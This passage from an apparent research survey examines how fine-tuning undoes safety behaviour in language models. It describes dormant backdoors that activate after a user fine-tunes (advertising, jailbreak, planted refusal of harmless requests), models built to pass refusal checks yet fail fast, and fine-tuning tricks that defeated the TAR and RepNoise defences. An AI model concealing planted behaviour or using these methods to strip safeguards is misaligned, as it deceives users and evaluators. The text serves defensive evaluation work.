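Gloaguen and colleagues describe FAB as strongly robust to how the user fine-tunes the model. They tested this with one planted behaviour on one model, a version of Llama-3.2-1B made to advertise McDonald's in unrelated answers after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the released model did this in 0.3% of its answers. A clean model almost never did it, even after fine-tuning, so the final attack success rate (ASR) is nearly the same as the difference between the two models' changes.

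When the user fine-tuned on PubMedQA with the paper's standard settings, which updated all the weights, the advertising rate rose to 43.6%, averaged over five runs. It reached only 8.8% with LoRA and 0.4% with SGD (plain gradient descent on random batches).

They varied the user's training in nine ways, one at a time. On PubMedQA, only three of these changes left the rate above 10%. Training for five times as long gave 31.1%, and the two changes that raised the step size gradually at the start of training gave 17.4% and 18.8%. Large early updates may therefore matter here, as they did for Llama-2 on SAMSum. Each of the three alternative step sizes brought the rate below 5% on all three datasets in this test.

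The SGD result may mean less than it seems to, because SGD usually needs much larger step sizes than AdamW, the optimiser in the standard settings. If Gloaguen and colleagues kept the step size the same, the model would have stayed dormant because SGD had barely changed its weights. The LoRA result, 0.2% on CodeAlpaca, is harder to dismiss because many users choose LoRA to save memory.

The advertising also faded with longer training on some data. On OpenMathInstruct it fell from 26.1% after 2,000 steps to 8.2% after 10,000. Other kinds of training also activated it, but less strongly than the standard settings did on PubMedQA. DPO gave 12.0%, and distillation, which trains a model to match another model's output probabilities, gave 6.7% to 17.0% depending on the data.

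Whether the planted behaviour appears can depend on the fine-tuning dataset. In the main advertising test, the rate was 0.1% after training on Alpaca and 48.3% after training on PubMedQA. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to Alpaca's plain answers, which they say directly oppose the planted behaviour. Alpaca also didn't activate a planted tendency to refuse harmless requests, but after training on OpenMathInstruct, the compromised 1B model refused 25.2% of such requests, compared with 3.1% for the clean model. Alpaca did activate the jailbreak behaviour, however, so no single dataset is a safe choice for users or a reliable test for evaluators.

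Gloaguen and colleagues point out that an attacker doesn't need every user to trigger the behaviour, which is a fair reason to worry about a popular model even at 8.8%. But the effect falls by four-fifths when the user switches to LoRA, so "robust" is a poor description of it. An evaluator who ran a single trial fine-tune with LoRA could easily get a reassuring result from a compromised model. Nobody repeated these tests on the jailbreak models, where the effect was larger, so it may be more robust there.

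Adding random noise to the weights, or storing them at very low precision, also revealed the attack by making the model advertise without any fine-tuning.

### Does the released model really look normal?

The released models looked normal on harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the compromised 3B model had an attack success rate of 3.1%, slightly lower than the clean model's 4.4%.

Gloaguen and colleagues say that the jailbreak models' capabilities stay close to those of the clean ones. This is roughly true of the 1B model, except on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its score fell from 36.9 to 29.2. The 3B model lost more. Its GSM8K score fell from 68.5 to 56.4, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 56.7 to 42.7. It improved on a set of science questions, from 67.9 to 74.7, and stayed within four points of the clean model on the other four tests. Comparing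 it with Meta's original would have revealed these changes.

Ordinary fine-tuning also causes losses of this size, so they wouldn't have known what was wrong. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained the clean 3B model on CodeAlpaca, its HumanEval score fell from 56.7 to 34.8. A drop in capability is therefore a good reason to run further tests, but poor evidence of a planted behaviour.

A publisher can also hide the performance lost by planting the behaviour if it makes the model better at something else. Gloaguen and colleagues gave a 3B model extra training in Galician and planted the advertising behaviour in it. It scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, against 42% for a comparison model without the extra training, so a user who wanted a Galician model would have preferred it. The model advertised in 1.4% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 92.3% after fine-tuning on PubMedQA.

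All these results come from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Simulating a user's fine-tuning throughout the attack takes far more computation than ordinary training, and Gloaguen and colleagues left larger models to future work. The extra computation would be less of an obstacle for a well-funded publisher, but the experiments don't show whether the attack gets easier or harder as models grow.

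### Deferred backdoors in image models

The idea of a backdoor that stays inactive until later training is older than FAB and comes from image classification, where the trigger is usually a faint or small pattern added to a picture. The attack succeeds if the model puts the picture in a class the attacker chose. Like FAB's keyword version, these attacks need both the later training and the trigger. They differ mainly in their assumptions about that training.

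The Latent Backdoor (2019) ties the trigger pattern to a class that the released model doesn't yet have, and becomes active when a user adds that class. It relies on the user leaving the early layers unchanged. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report in *Poison-then-Hide* that the attack's success rate drops from 99% to 0% when the user trains every layer. An unlearning request, rather than fine-tuning, activates UBA-Inf (2024). Shin and Park (2024) object in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* that few services offer unlearning and that the attacker has to take part in the activation.

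Shin and Park's own attack, DeferBad, needs only ordinary fine-tuning to activate it. They put a backdoor into the model, then trained the model to ignore the trigger pattern in a way that later training would undo. They based the idea partly on how fine-tuning weakens refusals. The concealment is shallow and the behaviour is still in the network, as in the suggested explanation for the probe-trained checkpoints.

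On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the concealed backdoor in a ResNet18 network had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.07%. Fine-tuning on clean images raised it to 94.07%, close to the 97.09% it had before concealment. The results varied with the network and the pattern. For a less visible pattern in a VGG16 network, fine-tuning raised the ASR from 0.60% to only 48.54%. Shin and Park assumed that the user would retrain on more images of the same kind, or on degraded versions of them. Even under that assumption, the ASR after fine-tuning was sometimes below 10% when the user trained more of the layers.

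In the attack by Jin and colleagues, the user can retrain the whole network for a new task, but the attacker must guess roughly what that task will be. They target vision encoders, which turn an image into numbers for a classifier to use. In one test, they took an encoder trained on everyday photographs and used a sample of aerial scenes to plant a backdoor, with "parking lot" as the chosen class. The ASR on aerial scenes was 0.01% at release and 87.05% after a user had fine-tuned the encoder on other aerial scenes. The ASR was also high when the user's scenes came from a different collection.

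The attack failed when the user's training data differed more from the attacker's. Jin and colleagues prepared one encoder with photographs of house numbers. When the user also trained on house numbers, the pattern made the model classify 45.22% of images from other classes as the attacker's digit. When the user trained on handwritten digits, the rate was 0.04%. The attack did work with LoRA, with a success rate of 54.98%, but that was a single run on a small network.

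Jin and colleagues also adapted FAB to vision encoders, with poor results. On the aerial scenes, the adapted version's attack success rate was 97.25% before fine-tuning and 22.40% afterwards, so the backdoor was already active at release and fine-tuning mostly removed it. This is weak evidence about FAB in language models, because the adaptation changed both the type of model and the
type of trigger.

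Their own before-and-after results don't include a clean encoder put through the same fine-tuning and tested with the same pattern, the control that made the FAB jailbreak figures interpretable. This matters because they designed the pattern to push clean fine-tuned models towards the target class. Some of the 87.05% might therefore appear in a clean encoder too, and without the control there is no way to calculate how much more the tampered encoder changed than a clean one.

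## Setting up a comparison of two checkpoints

Jin and colleagues could add their missing control only by training another encoder. Anyone comparing two checkpoints can have the same problem, because several early decisions are hard to change once the fine-tuning runs are over.

### The reference model

The best reference is usually the checkpoint from which the suspect model's publisher began fine-tuning. The two models share all their training up to that point, so a difference in fragility must come from what the publisher did afterwards. With a more distant reference, such as another company's chat model, the difference could come from anything in either model's history.

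An evaluator can't recreate the parent checkpoint from its training recipe alone. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model twice more from its original random seed, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. They gave every copy the same safety training and recorded how often it failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past refusals. The correlation between two models' failure rates was 0.985 when they shared a pre-training run. It was 0.844 when they came from separate runs with the same seed, not much above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Tiny differences in how the computers did the arithmetic apparently produced noticeably different models.

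Jailbreak results can also help check which parent model a model came from. Using only 50 random prompts, Chang and colleagues matched models to the correct one of 75 pre-training runs in 98% of attempts. However, all their models had the same kind of safety training, so a heavily fine-tuned model might not match its true parent.

A second reference, a control fine-tune, helps to establish whether the publisher did anything unusual. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each of their backdoored models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one case their detection tools gave as strong a result for the control as for the backdoored model, so the apparent detection was only a sign of fine-tuning. For fragility, the control would be the parent fine-tuned on the data the publisher claims to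 have used. If the control is as fragile as the suspect, the claimed data are enough to explain the suspect's fragility.

### The safety behaviour

Refusing harmful requests and lacking knowledge that has been removed are different behaviours, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other. The scoring method also matters. Chang and colleagues count answers that don't refuse, while StrongREJECT scores how useful the answers are. The probe-trained checkpoints almost never refused outright, so they would look almost completely unsafe by the first measure, even though they scored low on StrongREJECT.

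Automatic judges also make mistakes. In the jailbreak study, the average non-refusal rate was 52.8% according to the main judge, but 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. An error like this matters little to a comparison if it affects both checkpoints equally. But fine-tuning changes how a model writes, which may change the error, so people should read a sample of answers from both checkpoints before and after training.

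### The later training and its budget

Harmful fine-tuning is the natural choice for weights that anyone can download, since someone will eventually try it. Benign fine-tuning suits a model meant for ordinary customers, and it can also activate a behaviour that a publisher planted for those customers. To test whether unlearned knowledge will return, the evaluator should train on material related to the forget set. The choice of data can decide the result, as it did when the ranking of Llama 3 8B Instruct and the probe-trained checkpoints reversed after the fine-tuning data changed.

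Too large a fine-tuning budget can hide a difference between checkpoints. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a Llama 3.1 model, aligned with DPO, whose ASR rose from 0% to 66.96% after fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca. With 5,000 examples it reached 67.88%, so an evaluator who tested only at that point couldn't distinguish this model from one whose safety behaviour lasted much longer. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on up to 200 harmless examples. By the end, six of the seven complied with all fifty harmful test prompts, so those six couldn't be ranked by their final scores. This is another reason to keep the whole curve, with most of the test points early.

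The number of training steps doesn't fully describe an attack's budget. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists earlier attacks by their maximum number of steps, but warns that they are difficult to compare because the models, data, text lengths, batch sizes and other settings vary. Some of the listed runs also continued long after the attack had worked. An evaluator should therefore record when the safety behaviour failed as well as when training stopped.

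Both checkpoints should receive the same examples. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also drew its different mixtures of harmful and benign conversations as nested subsets of the same two pools. Changing the harmful share therefore didn't introduce an unrelated set of conversations, which could have affected the result by itself.

### Access

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a hosted model may be testing more than its weights, because the company may run a separate filter over the answers. That filter won't come with the weights if the company later releases them. It's worth finding out early whether the evaluator can get token probabilities, weights or a fine-tuning service, and whether the same access exists for the reference checkpoint.

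### Do the two match today?

The first check compares the two checkpoints' attack success rates (ASR) on the same prompts, with the same judge and sampling settings. A small set of prompts is weak evidence that the checkpoints match. A model with no failures on 60 prompts could still have a true failure rate of nearly 5%. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference in ASR still counts as a match.

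Two checkpoints can also have the same ASR but fail on different prompts. If each fails on ten prompts out of a hundred, with no overlap, they agree on only eighty. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore measures consistency, or how often models give the same prediction for the same input, as well as the spread in their average scores. Jailbreaks developed against one checkpoint are also a poor basis for comparison. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective of 91 attack templates was still the best in 67% of pairs after a new round of safety training, and in 27% after a new pre-training run.

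The second check compares probabilities instead of finished answers. For a text x, the KL divergence from reference R to suspect S at the next token is

KL = Σᵥ p_R(v | x) · log[p_R(v | x) / p_S(v | x)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This can reveal a gap that ASR misses, such as the earlier one between refusal probabilities of 0.99 (here the reference) and 0.6 (the suspect). Treating everything other than a refusal as one outcome, the divergence is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.6) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.4), or about 0.46, compared with 0 for identical predictions. The evaluator should average the divergence over harmful prompts separately, because a large body of ordinary text would swamp a difference that appears only there.

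Capability scores are the third check. They can reveal side effects, such as the lower mathematics score of the 3B model with the planted jailbreak. They also matter after the trial fine-tuning, because a model that no longer writes coherent text may seem safe when it just can't give a useful answer.

### Why a match on refusals is weak evidence

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that refuse harmful requests like their parent models but stop refusing sooner when fine-tuned on harmful data. They fine-tuned both the parent and altered models this way, testing each on 60 harmful requests after every five steps. The last column shows the average number of steps, over three runs, before compliance reached 80%.

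| Model | ASR before, parent / altered | Steps to 80%, parent / altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% / 0% | 10 / 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% / 0% | 16.7 / 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% / 5% | 25 / 5 |

The altered models had looked slightly safer, if anything. Their helpfulness on harmless requests barely changed, and a probe trained on each parent's activations gave almost identical scores for both versions. Jailbreak prompts worked better on the altered Llama but worse on the altered Gemma, so they were not a consistent warning sign. The test could not record a failure before five steps, so the real gap may be larger. The altered models also failed first on harmful data from a source Jiang and colleagues hadn't used to build them.

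This proves that such models can exist, but gives little evidence of how common they are. In a small survey of five released models, one of which had its safety training removed, the same team found no large hidden weakness in the four aligned ones.

A closer match on output probabilities would be stronger evidence but not proof, as the two-weight example showed. Matching is still necessary, because otherwise a checkpoint might fail sooner only because it started out less safe.

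### How many seeds

Two models can differ by several percentage points in attack success rate (ASR) through chance alone. Chang and colleagues made 150 models from 25 pre-training datasets, with three pre-training seeds for each dataset and two safety-training seeds for each resulting model. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in average ASR, the pre-training run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for the remaining 19%. A single model estimated its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Using three pre-training runs reduced the error to 1.99 points (3.44/√3). Comparing two datasets using one model each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

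These figures give a rough margin for present behaviour. The two kinds of seed together account for 51% of the variance, so varying the order of the safety data alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.44·√(19/51) = 2.1 points. The difference between two models has √2 times the standard deviation of either one. Two models trained by the same method from the same pre-training run could easily differ by up to 1.96·√2·2.1, or about 6 points. For models from separate runs, the figure is between 9 and 10 points.

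To plan a comparison, let σ be the standard deviation between repeat runs and D the smallest difference worth detecting. A standard formula for the number of runs per checkpoint is

n ≈ 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(σ/D)² ≈ 15.7·(σ/D)²,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting D at the usual 5% significance level.

However, the jailbreak study measured present behaviour, whereas the noise in a fragility test comes from the trial fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, repeat runs of Gemma-2-9B ended with between 48% and 80% compliance, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

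| Source of the spread | σ (points) | n for D = 5 | n for D = 10 | n for D = 20 | n for D = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of safety data (Chang and colleagues) | 2.1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New pre-training run as well (Chang and colleagues) | 3.4 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning the 1B Llama model | 3.9 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B (Lee and colleagues) | 17 | 182 | 46 | 12 | 3 |

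The formula is too optimistic when n is very small, and a single run can't show how much results vary between runs. Four runs per checkpoint is a reasonable start for detecting differences of 40 points or more, like those from the planted jailbreaks. Detecting the three-to-five-point differences that Hsiung and colleagues found between kinds of safety data would take far more runs.

Repeating the trial fine-tuning supports a claim only about these two checkpoints. To claim that a training method makes models fragile, a researcher would need several checkpoints trained independently with that method.

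### What model-diffing tools register

Model diffing compares two models' internals or outputs to find what fine-tuning changed. Current tools mostly look for new content or behaviour, so they may miss hidden fragility.

The simplest is the method in Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*. For each token v and text x it calculates

Δᵥ(x) = (suspect's logit for v) − (reference's logit for v),

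where a logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. It then lists the tokens that fine-tuning raises most often across ordinary text. A model trained on documents about baking might favour "cake" even in unrelated passages. The method needs the logits of both models and a shared vocabulary of tokens.

Crosscoders learn a dictionary of features that can reconstruct both models' activations, then pick out features that belong mainly to one model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, trained theirs on about 200 million tokens and tested it on ten models with planted traits such as false beliefs or a secret word.

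A third approach takes the main directions in which the weights changed and translates them into words. The best version in Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparison ranked a word describing the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Reordering a network's hidden units, which doesn't affect its outputs, moved the right word from first place to 101st. Comparing outputs still worked then, but failed when the researchers had trained the model not to favour the telltale words on ordinary prompts.

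None of these three studies tested whether its tools can detect a difference in fragility. The closest case is a model with a backdoor that switches off refusals. For that model, the weight comparison produced words such as "sorry" and "illegal". This showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not how much training it would take to remove them.

Lee and colleagues tested whether comparing activations predicts the effect of later fine-tuning. They compared a chat model with its pre-trained version and looked for directions that vary much more in the chat model. Their score is higher when these directions separate harmful from harmless prompts, especially in later layers, and lie far from a known refusal direction. Among the five models that were safe before fine-tuning, Gemma had the lowest score and was the only one that did not reach full compliance after training on 200 harmless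 examples. A random ranking would have put Gemma last one time in five. Gemma also reached full compliance with some smaller training sets, so even this result depends on how many examples the evaluator uses.

### A ladder of measurements

The available measurements range from observing the model to retraining it.

| Measurement | What it needs | Explained in |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes only: outputs, or probes of activations | Prompts for outputs, weights for activations | "Predicting relearning from knowledge left in the representations" |
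| Perturbed weights | Weights, and a new set of forward passes for each change | "Testing with weight noise and quantisation" |
| Gradients and curvature | Weights, suitable data, and more memory | "Reading fragility from gradients, curvature and distance" |
| Short benign training | Weights or a fine-tuning service | "Measuring fragility directly by fine-tuning" |
| Full red-team fine-tuning | The same, plus attack data and many repeat runs | "Measuring fragility directly by fine-tuning" |

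A measurement that takes more compute doesn't always require more access to the model. A customer of a fine-tuning service may be able to run the short benign test without seeing the weights, which the two measurements above it require even though they take less compute. For the measurements that take the most compute, even two checkpoints with three datasets and four seeds require 24 training runs.

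Jiang and colleagues would rely more on another test, which makes small, targeted changes to the activations while the model answers, and use fine-tuning as confirmation. The activation test needs access to the weights but no training run or collection of harmful answers. It made the altered models comply with 54% to 86% of harmful requests, compared with 3% to 48% for their parents. But Jiang and colleagues had built the altered models to be vulnerable to changes in their activations, which gave the test an advantage it wouldn't have on a checkpoint whose history is unknown. If the worry is about retraining, a trial fine-tune is a more direct test.

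## Measuring fragility directly by fine-tuning

Red-team fine-tuning is the most direct way to measure how much training it takes to undo a safety behaviour. An evaluator fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful or benign data and records how fast its safety fails. Every measurement that takes less compute is an attempt to predict this result without the fine-tuning, so the result itself has to be reliable.

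If a model's refusals fail after 50 steps of fine-tuning, the evaluator knows that 50 steps were enough to undo them. Refusals that last for 500 steps are weaker evidence, because a different step size, dataset or random seed might have undone them.

### Turning a curve into one number

Evaluators usually reduce the curve of attack success rate (ASR) against training steps to a single number, such as the ASR at a fixed step, the first step at which ASR reaches a threshold, or the area under the curve. Dividing the area by the number of steps gives the average ASR over the run.

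Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose another summary, the tamper resistance integral (TRI), which also takes account of the model's general ability:

TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) · capability(t) dt,

where T is the length of the run in steps, and safety and capability both lie between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies them, a model can't score well by becoming useless. (The published formula leaves out the division by T, but the reported scores, all below 0.4, make sense only with it.) A higher TRI means a more resistant model.

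These summaries can rank the same two models differently. Suppose an evaluator tests checkpoints A and B every 100 steps and measures safety as 1 − ASR.

| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of A | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| ASR of B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Capability of A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Capability of B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

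Joining the points with straight lines gives the following results.

| Summary | A | B | More fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR at step 200 | 40% | 0% | A |
| ASR at step 500 | 40% | 90% | B |
| First check with ASR of at least 30% | 100 | 400 | A |
| First check with ASR of at least 50% | more than 500 | 400 | B |
| Average ASR over the run | 36% | 27% | A |
| TRI | 0.384 | 0.249 | B |

A is quicker to weaken a little, but B is easier to weaken a lot. The last two rows rank A and B differently only because B also loses half its general capability. If B's capability had stayed at 0.6, its TRI would have been 0.438, better than A's.

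The number of fine-tuning steps to a threshold is probably the best headline figure for comparing two checkpoints, because it is closest to the definition of fragility. The evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing the curves and report capability separately. *DETER* (2026), a study of pre-training methods meant to resist tampering, uses a version that suits comparisons well, dividing the number of fine-tuning tokens one model needs to reach a threshold by the number a baseline model needs. A ratio of 2 means the first model takes twice as much data to retrain.

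How often the models are checked also matters. *DETER* scored its models after every step, while Dahlgren and Muhamed scored theirs every 100 steps. Jiang and colleagues' weakened models and their parents all failed well before step 100, so checking every 100 steps would have missed the difference between them.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models by TRI after 500 steps of training on biology texts. They measured safety as the share of questions about hazardous biology that a model got wrong. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, and a version of Llama 3 8B hardened against tampering came last with 0.145. They describe the rankings as stable when the attack changes, but halving the batch size lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.314 to 0.292, which would be enough to move it from fifth place to sixth.

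They also report that another hardened Llama did better than an undefended baseline, by 0.321 to 0.316. That gap is about a quarter of the batch-size effect. The comparison also lacks the right reference model, because the hardened model came from Llama 3 and the baseline was Llama 3.1. TRI depends on absolute scores, so a model with little general knowledge will get a low TRI even if fine-tuning changes nothing. TRI is therefore most useful for comparing checkpoints that start out alike.

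### A hardened model and its retests

The model that came last in that ranking is also the best-known example of a direct test giving too favourable a result. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method used to train it, TAR (tampering attack resistance). The researchers first made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous material. Then, over 750 rounds, they simulated attackers who fine-tuned the model for 64 steps, and adjusted the weights so that the model would be very uncertain about hazardous text after these attacks. Another part of the objective preserved the model's other abilities.

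The team tested TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity. The attacks differed in their data, optimiser, step size, batch size and number of steps (500 by default), and in whether they updated all the weights. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons, where random guessing scores 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

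| Field | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

The results after attack are averages over all the attacks in each field, but an attacker needs only one that works. If four of the 26 biosecurity attacks had restored the knowledge completely and the other 22 had done nothing, the average would have been 34.6%, close to the reported 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and similar methods, and against some step sizes unlike those used in training. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After five attacks, the average ASR was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

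Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which trains a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. They used the developers' released checkpoints and mostly kept to the kinds of fine-tuning that the developers claimed their defences could resist.

Qi and colleagues began by changing only the random seed. The original RepNoise test used the training data in a fixed order, so every repeat gave the same result. When they shuffled the data and ran the attack five times, the most harmful run at two of the three step sizes left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended model. For TAR, they repeated three of the original biosecurity attacks five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised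 accuracy to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new results, but the most successful run of each attack exceeded 60%.

If a fine-tuning attack succeeds in 30% of runs, a single run will make the model look durable 70% of the time, but an attacker who tries five seeds has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators should therefore report the average run, which is a better guide to what will happen to an ordinary customer, as well as the worst run, which is closer to what a determined attacker will get. Both checkpoints need the same number of runs, since the worst of ten tends to be worse than the worst of three.

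The training software also affected the results. The original tests of both defences used custom code for the attacks. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used public training library, the attacks generally became more consistent and more successful, and RepNoise did no better than the undefended model.

They also found that an attack which had sometimes failed against TAR succeeded consistently when the step size rose more gradually at the start and declined later. Training on the data that TAR's developers had used to preserve the model's other abilities also restored much of the hazardous knowledge.

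The loss curves help explain this. In two of the original attacks, the first gradients were so large that the loss spiked, probably because the first updates damaged the model. The more gradual start largely removed the spike. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar problem during development, when an earlier training objective raised the attacker's loss for only the first few steps. After they changed the objective, their simulated attackers failed throughout the run. But the finished model's resistance to those two attacks still seems to have depended on large early updates, which an attacker can avoid.

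One of the failures appeared without any fine-tuning. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the usual test format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or people read off its answers, it scored above 45%. The developers had independently found biology texts in the data meant to preserve other abilities, and they released a second version without those texts, which did not have the same weakness.

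But the second version had other faults. It often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, down from 74.4% for the original Llama. Its score fell less, from 65.7% to 55.0%, on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge that Tamirisa and colleagues had used to measure retained abilities. The model also gave harmful answers to 18.8% of a standard set of harmful instructions, up from 4.3%, so protecting one safety behaviour seems to have weakened another.

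Qi and colleagues studied only two defences and accept that both may make attacks harder in some cases. Still, the claims for TAR have weakened. By their account, the version they examined claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The current version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

### Searching for the most harmful settings

If small changes in settings can reverse a result, an evaluator can search over the settings instead of choosing one. Hossain and colleagues did this in TamperBench, their comparison of 21 models. For each fine-tuning attack, they ran forty trials with an automatic search that varied settings such as the step size, number of steps and prompt format, using earlier results to choose what to try next. They used fixed settings for the one other attack, which alters the model's internal inputs without changing its weights, because it took seven or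 eight times as much computation.

The team searched only for the most harmful answers and applied its limit of a one-tenth drop in general knowledge afterwards, using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the most harmful result for Qwen3-8B with all its weights updated came from a model whose score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to harmful requests but is unlikely to be much use to anyone. The limit is somewhat noisy because, with 560 questions, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, and a tenth of 45% is only 4.5 points. Chance could therefore easily decide whether a borderline trial counted.

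The most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful answers together with wording that gets past refusals. It gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84 on StrongREJECT. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an ordinary harmful dataset is probably enough to compare two checkpoints.

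The rankings of models are harder to use. All the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. Qwen3-4B ended up less harmful than its pre-trained version (0.76 against 0.84), but in the Llama 3 family the chat models usually ended up more harmful than the pre-trained ones. The Llama chat and pre-trained models generally refused about equally often after the attacks, but the chat models wrote better answers. The smallest models can look resistant because they write worse answers. Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84, although their refusal rates were similar (12% and 10%). Anyone using StrongREJECT to measure fragility should therefore look at the refusal rate separately.

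TamperBench also records how harmful a model can become within the budget, not how quickly, so a much weaker attack can be more informative. Hossain and colleagues tried one with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 for harmfulness, and a version hardened with a defence called Booster scored 0.07. The team had tuned Booster's settings against this weak attack, which exaggerates its benefit. Still, an evaluator who used only the full-strength LoRA attack would have seen almost no difference between the two checkpoints, because every hardened model in the same experiment scored at least 0.82 after it.

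How hardened models rank also depends on how the results are summarised. Among the five ready-made hardened models in TamperBench, TAR had by far the highest refusal rate after malicious attacks, 38% compared with about 10% for its undefended parent. Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked a TAR model last because their score also counts lost abilities. Both verdicts are reasonable, since TAR scored 18% on MMLU-Pro in TamperBench before any attack, compared with about 45% for its parent.

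*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and other work from 2026 found that safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning can also fail without any training. Durability under training is therefore only one part of a model's safety.

### How a direct test can mislead

The most common weakness is using a single step size for every model. Dahlgren and Muhamed did this for all eleven of theirs, so some of the differences in their ranking may come from how well the step size suited each model. *DETER* instead uses, for each model and seed, the step size that reached the threshold fastest. This compares checkpoints more fairly, provided each gets the same number of attempts.

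The optimiser can matter in the same way. The models in *DETER* were pre-trained with an optimiser called Muon, and fine-tuning them with the more common AdamW was slower, so an evaluator who used only AdamW would have overestimated their durability. Hossain and colleagues searched over three optimisers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found none stronger than AdamW, so AdamW remains a sensible default for similar models. Two checkpoints with a common parent will usually share a pre-training optimiser, but a more distant reference model may have been pre-trained with a different one.

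Fine-tuning for too few steps or on too little data can make both checkpoints look durable. In the same experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the harmful dataset from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. A good rule is to keep training until the reference model fails, because if neither checkpoint fails within the budget, the evaluator learns very little about which is more fragile.

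A model that has stopped working can look safe. The TAR model's average safety score in TamperTest was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. Hossain and colleagues saw this directly in the TAR model they tested, which gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses to a multiple-choice test. More lenient marking raised its score only from 18% to 24%, so most of the drop in its score was real.

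A model can also look safe because it refuses everything. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how benign fine-tuning damages safety, the researchers trained some models on refusals as a control. One began to refuse indiscriminately and so did well on every safety measure. The researchers reported the experiment as unresolved because they couldn't tell whether the model had stayed safe or had just lost the ability to respond selectively. Testing with harmless prompts, especially ones that sound dangerous, would reveal this problem.

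The method of counting refusals can also favour one checkpoint. A simple approach searches the answers for phrases such as "I can't help". *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that 535 of 1,800 answers contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by a safety classifier, in runs where some layers were held fixed during fine-tuning. Many of these answers restated the request and then commented on its legal or ethical problems. A phrase search may therefore count the same behaviour differently in two checkpoints.

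Training can differ between runs even when they use the same seed. In that study, LoRA runs that shared a seed but adapted different numbers of components received their data in different orders. Saving the order of the examples and reusing it is a safer way to give two checkpoints identical training.

### A short trial on harmless data

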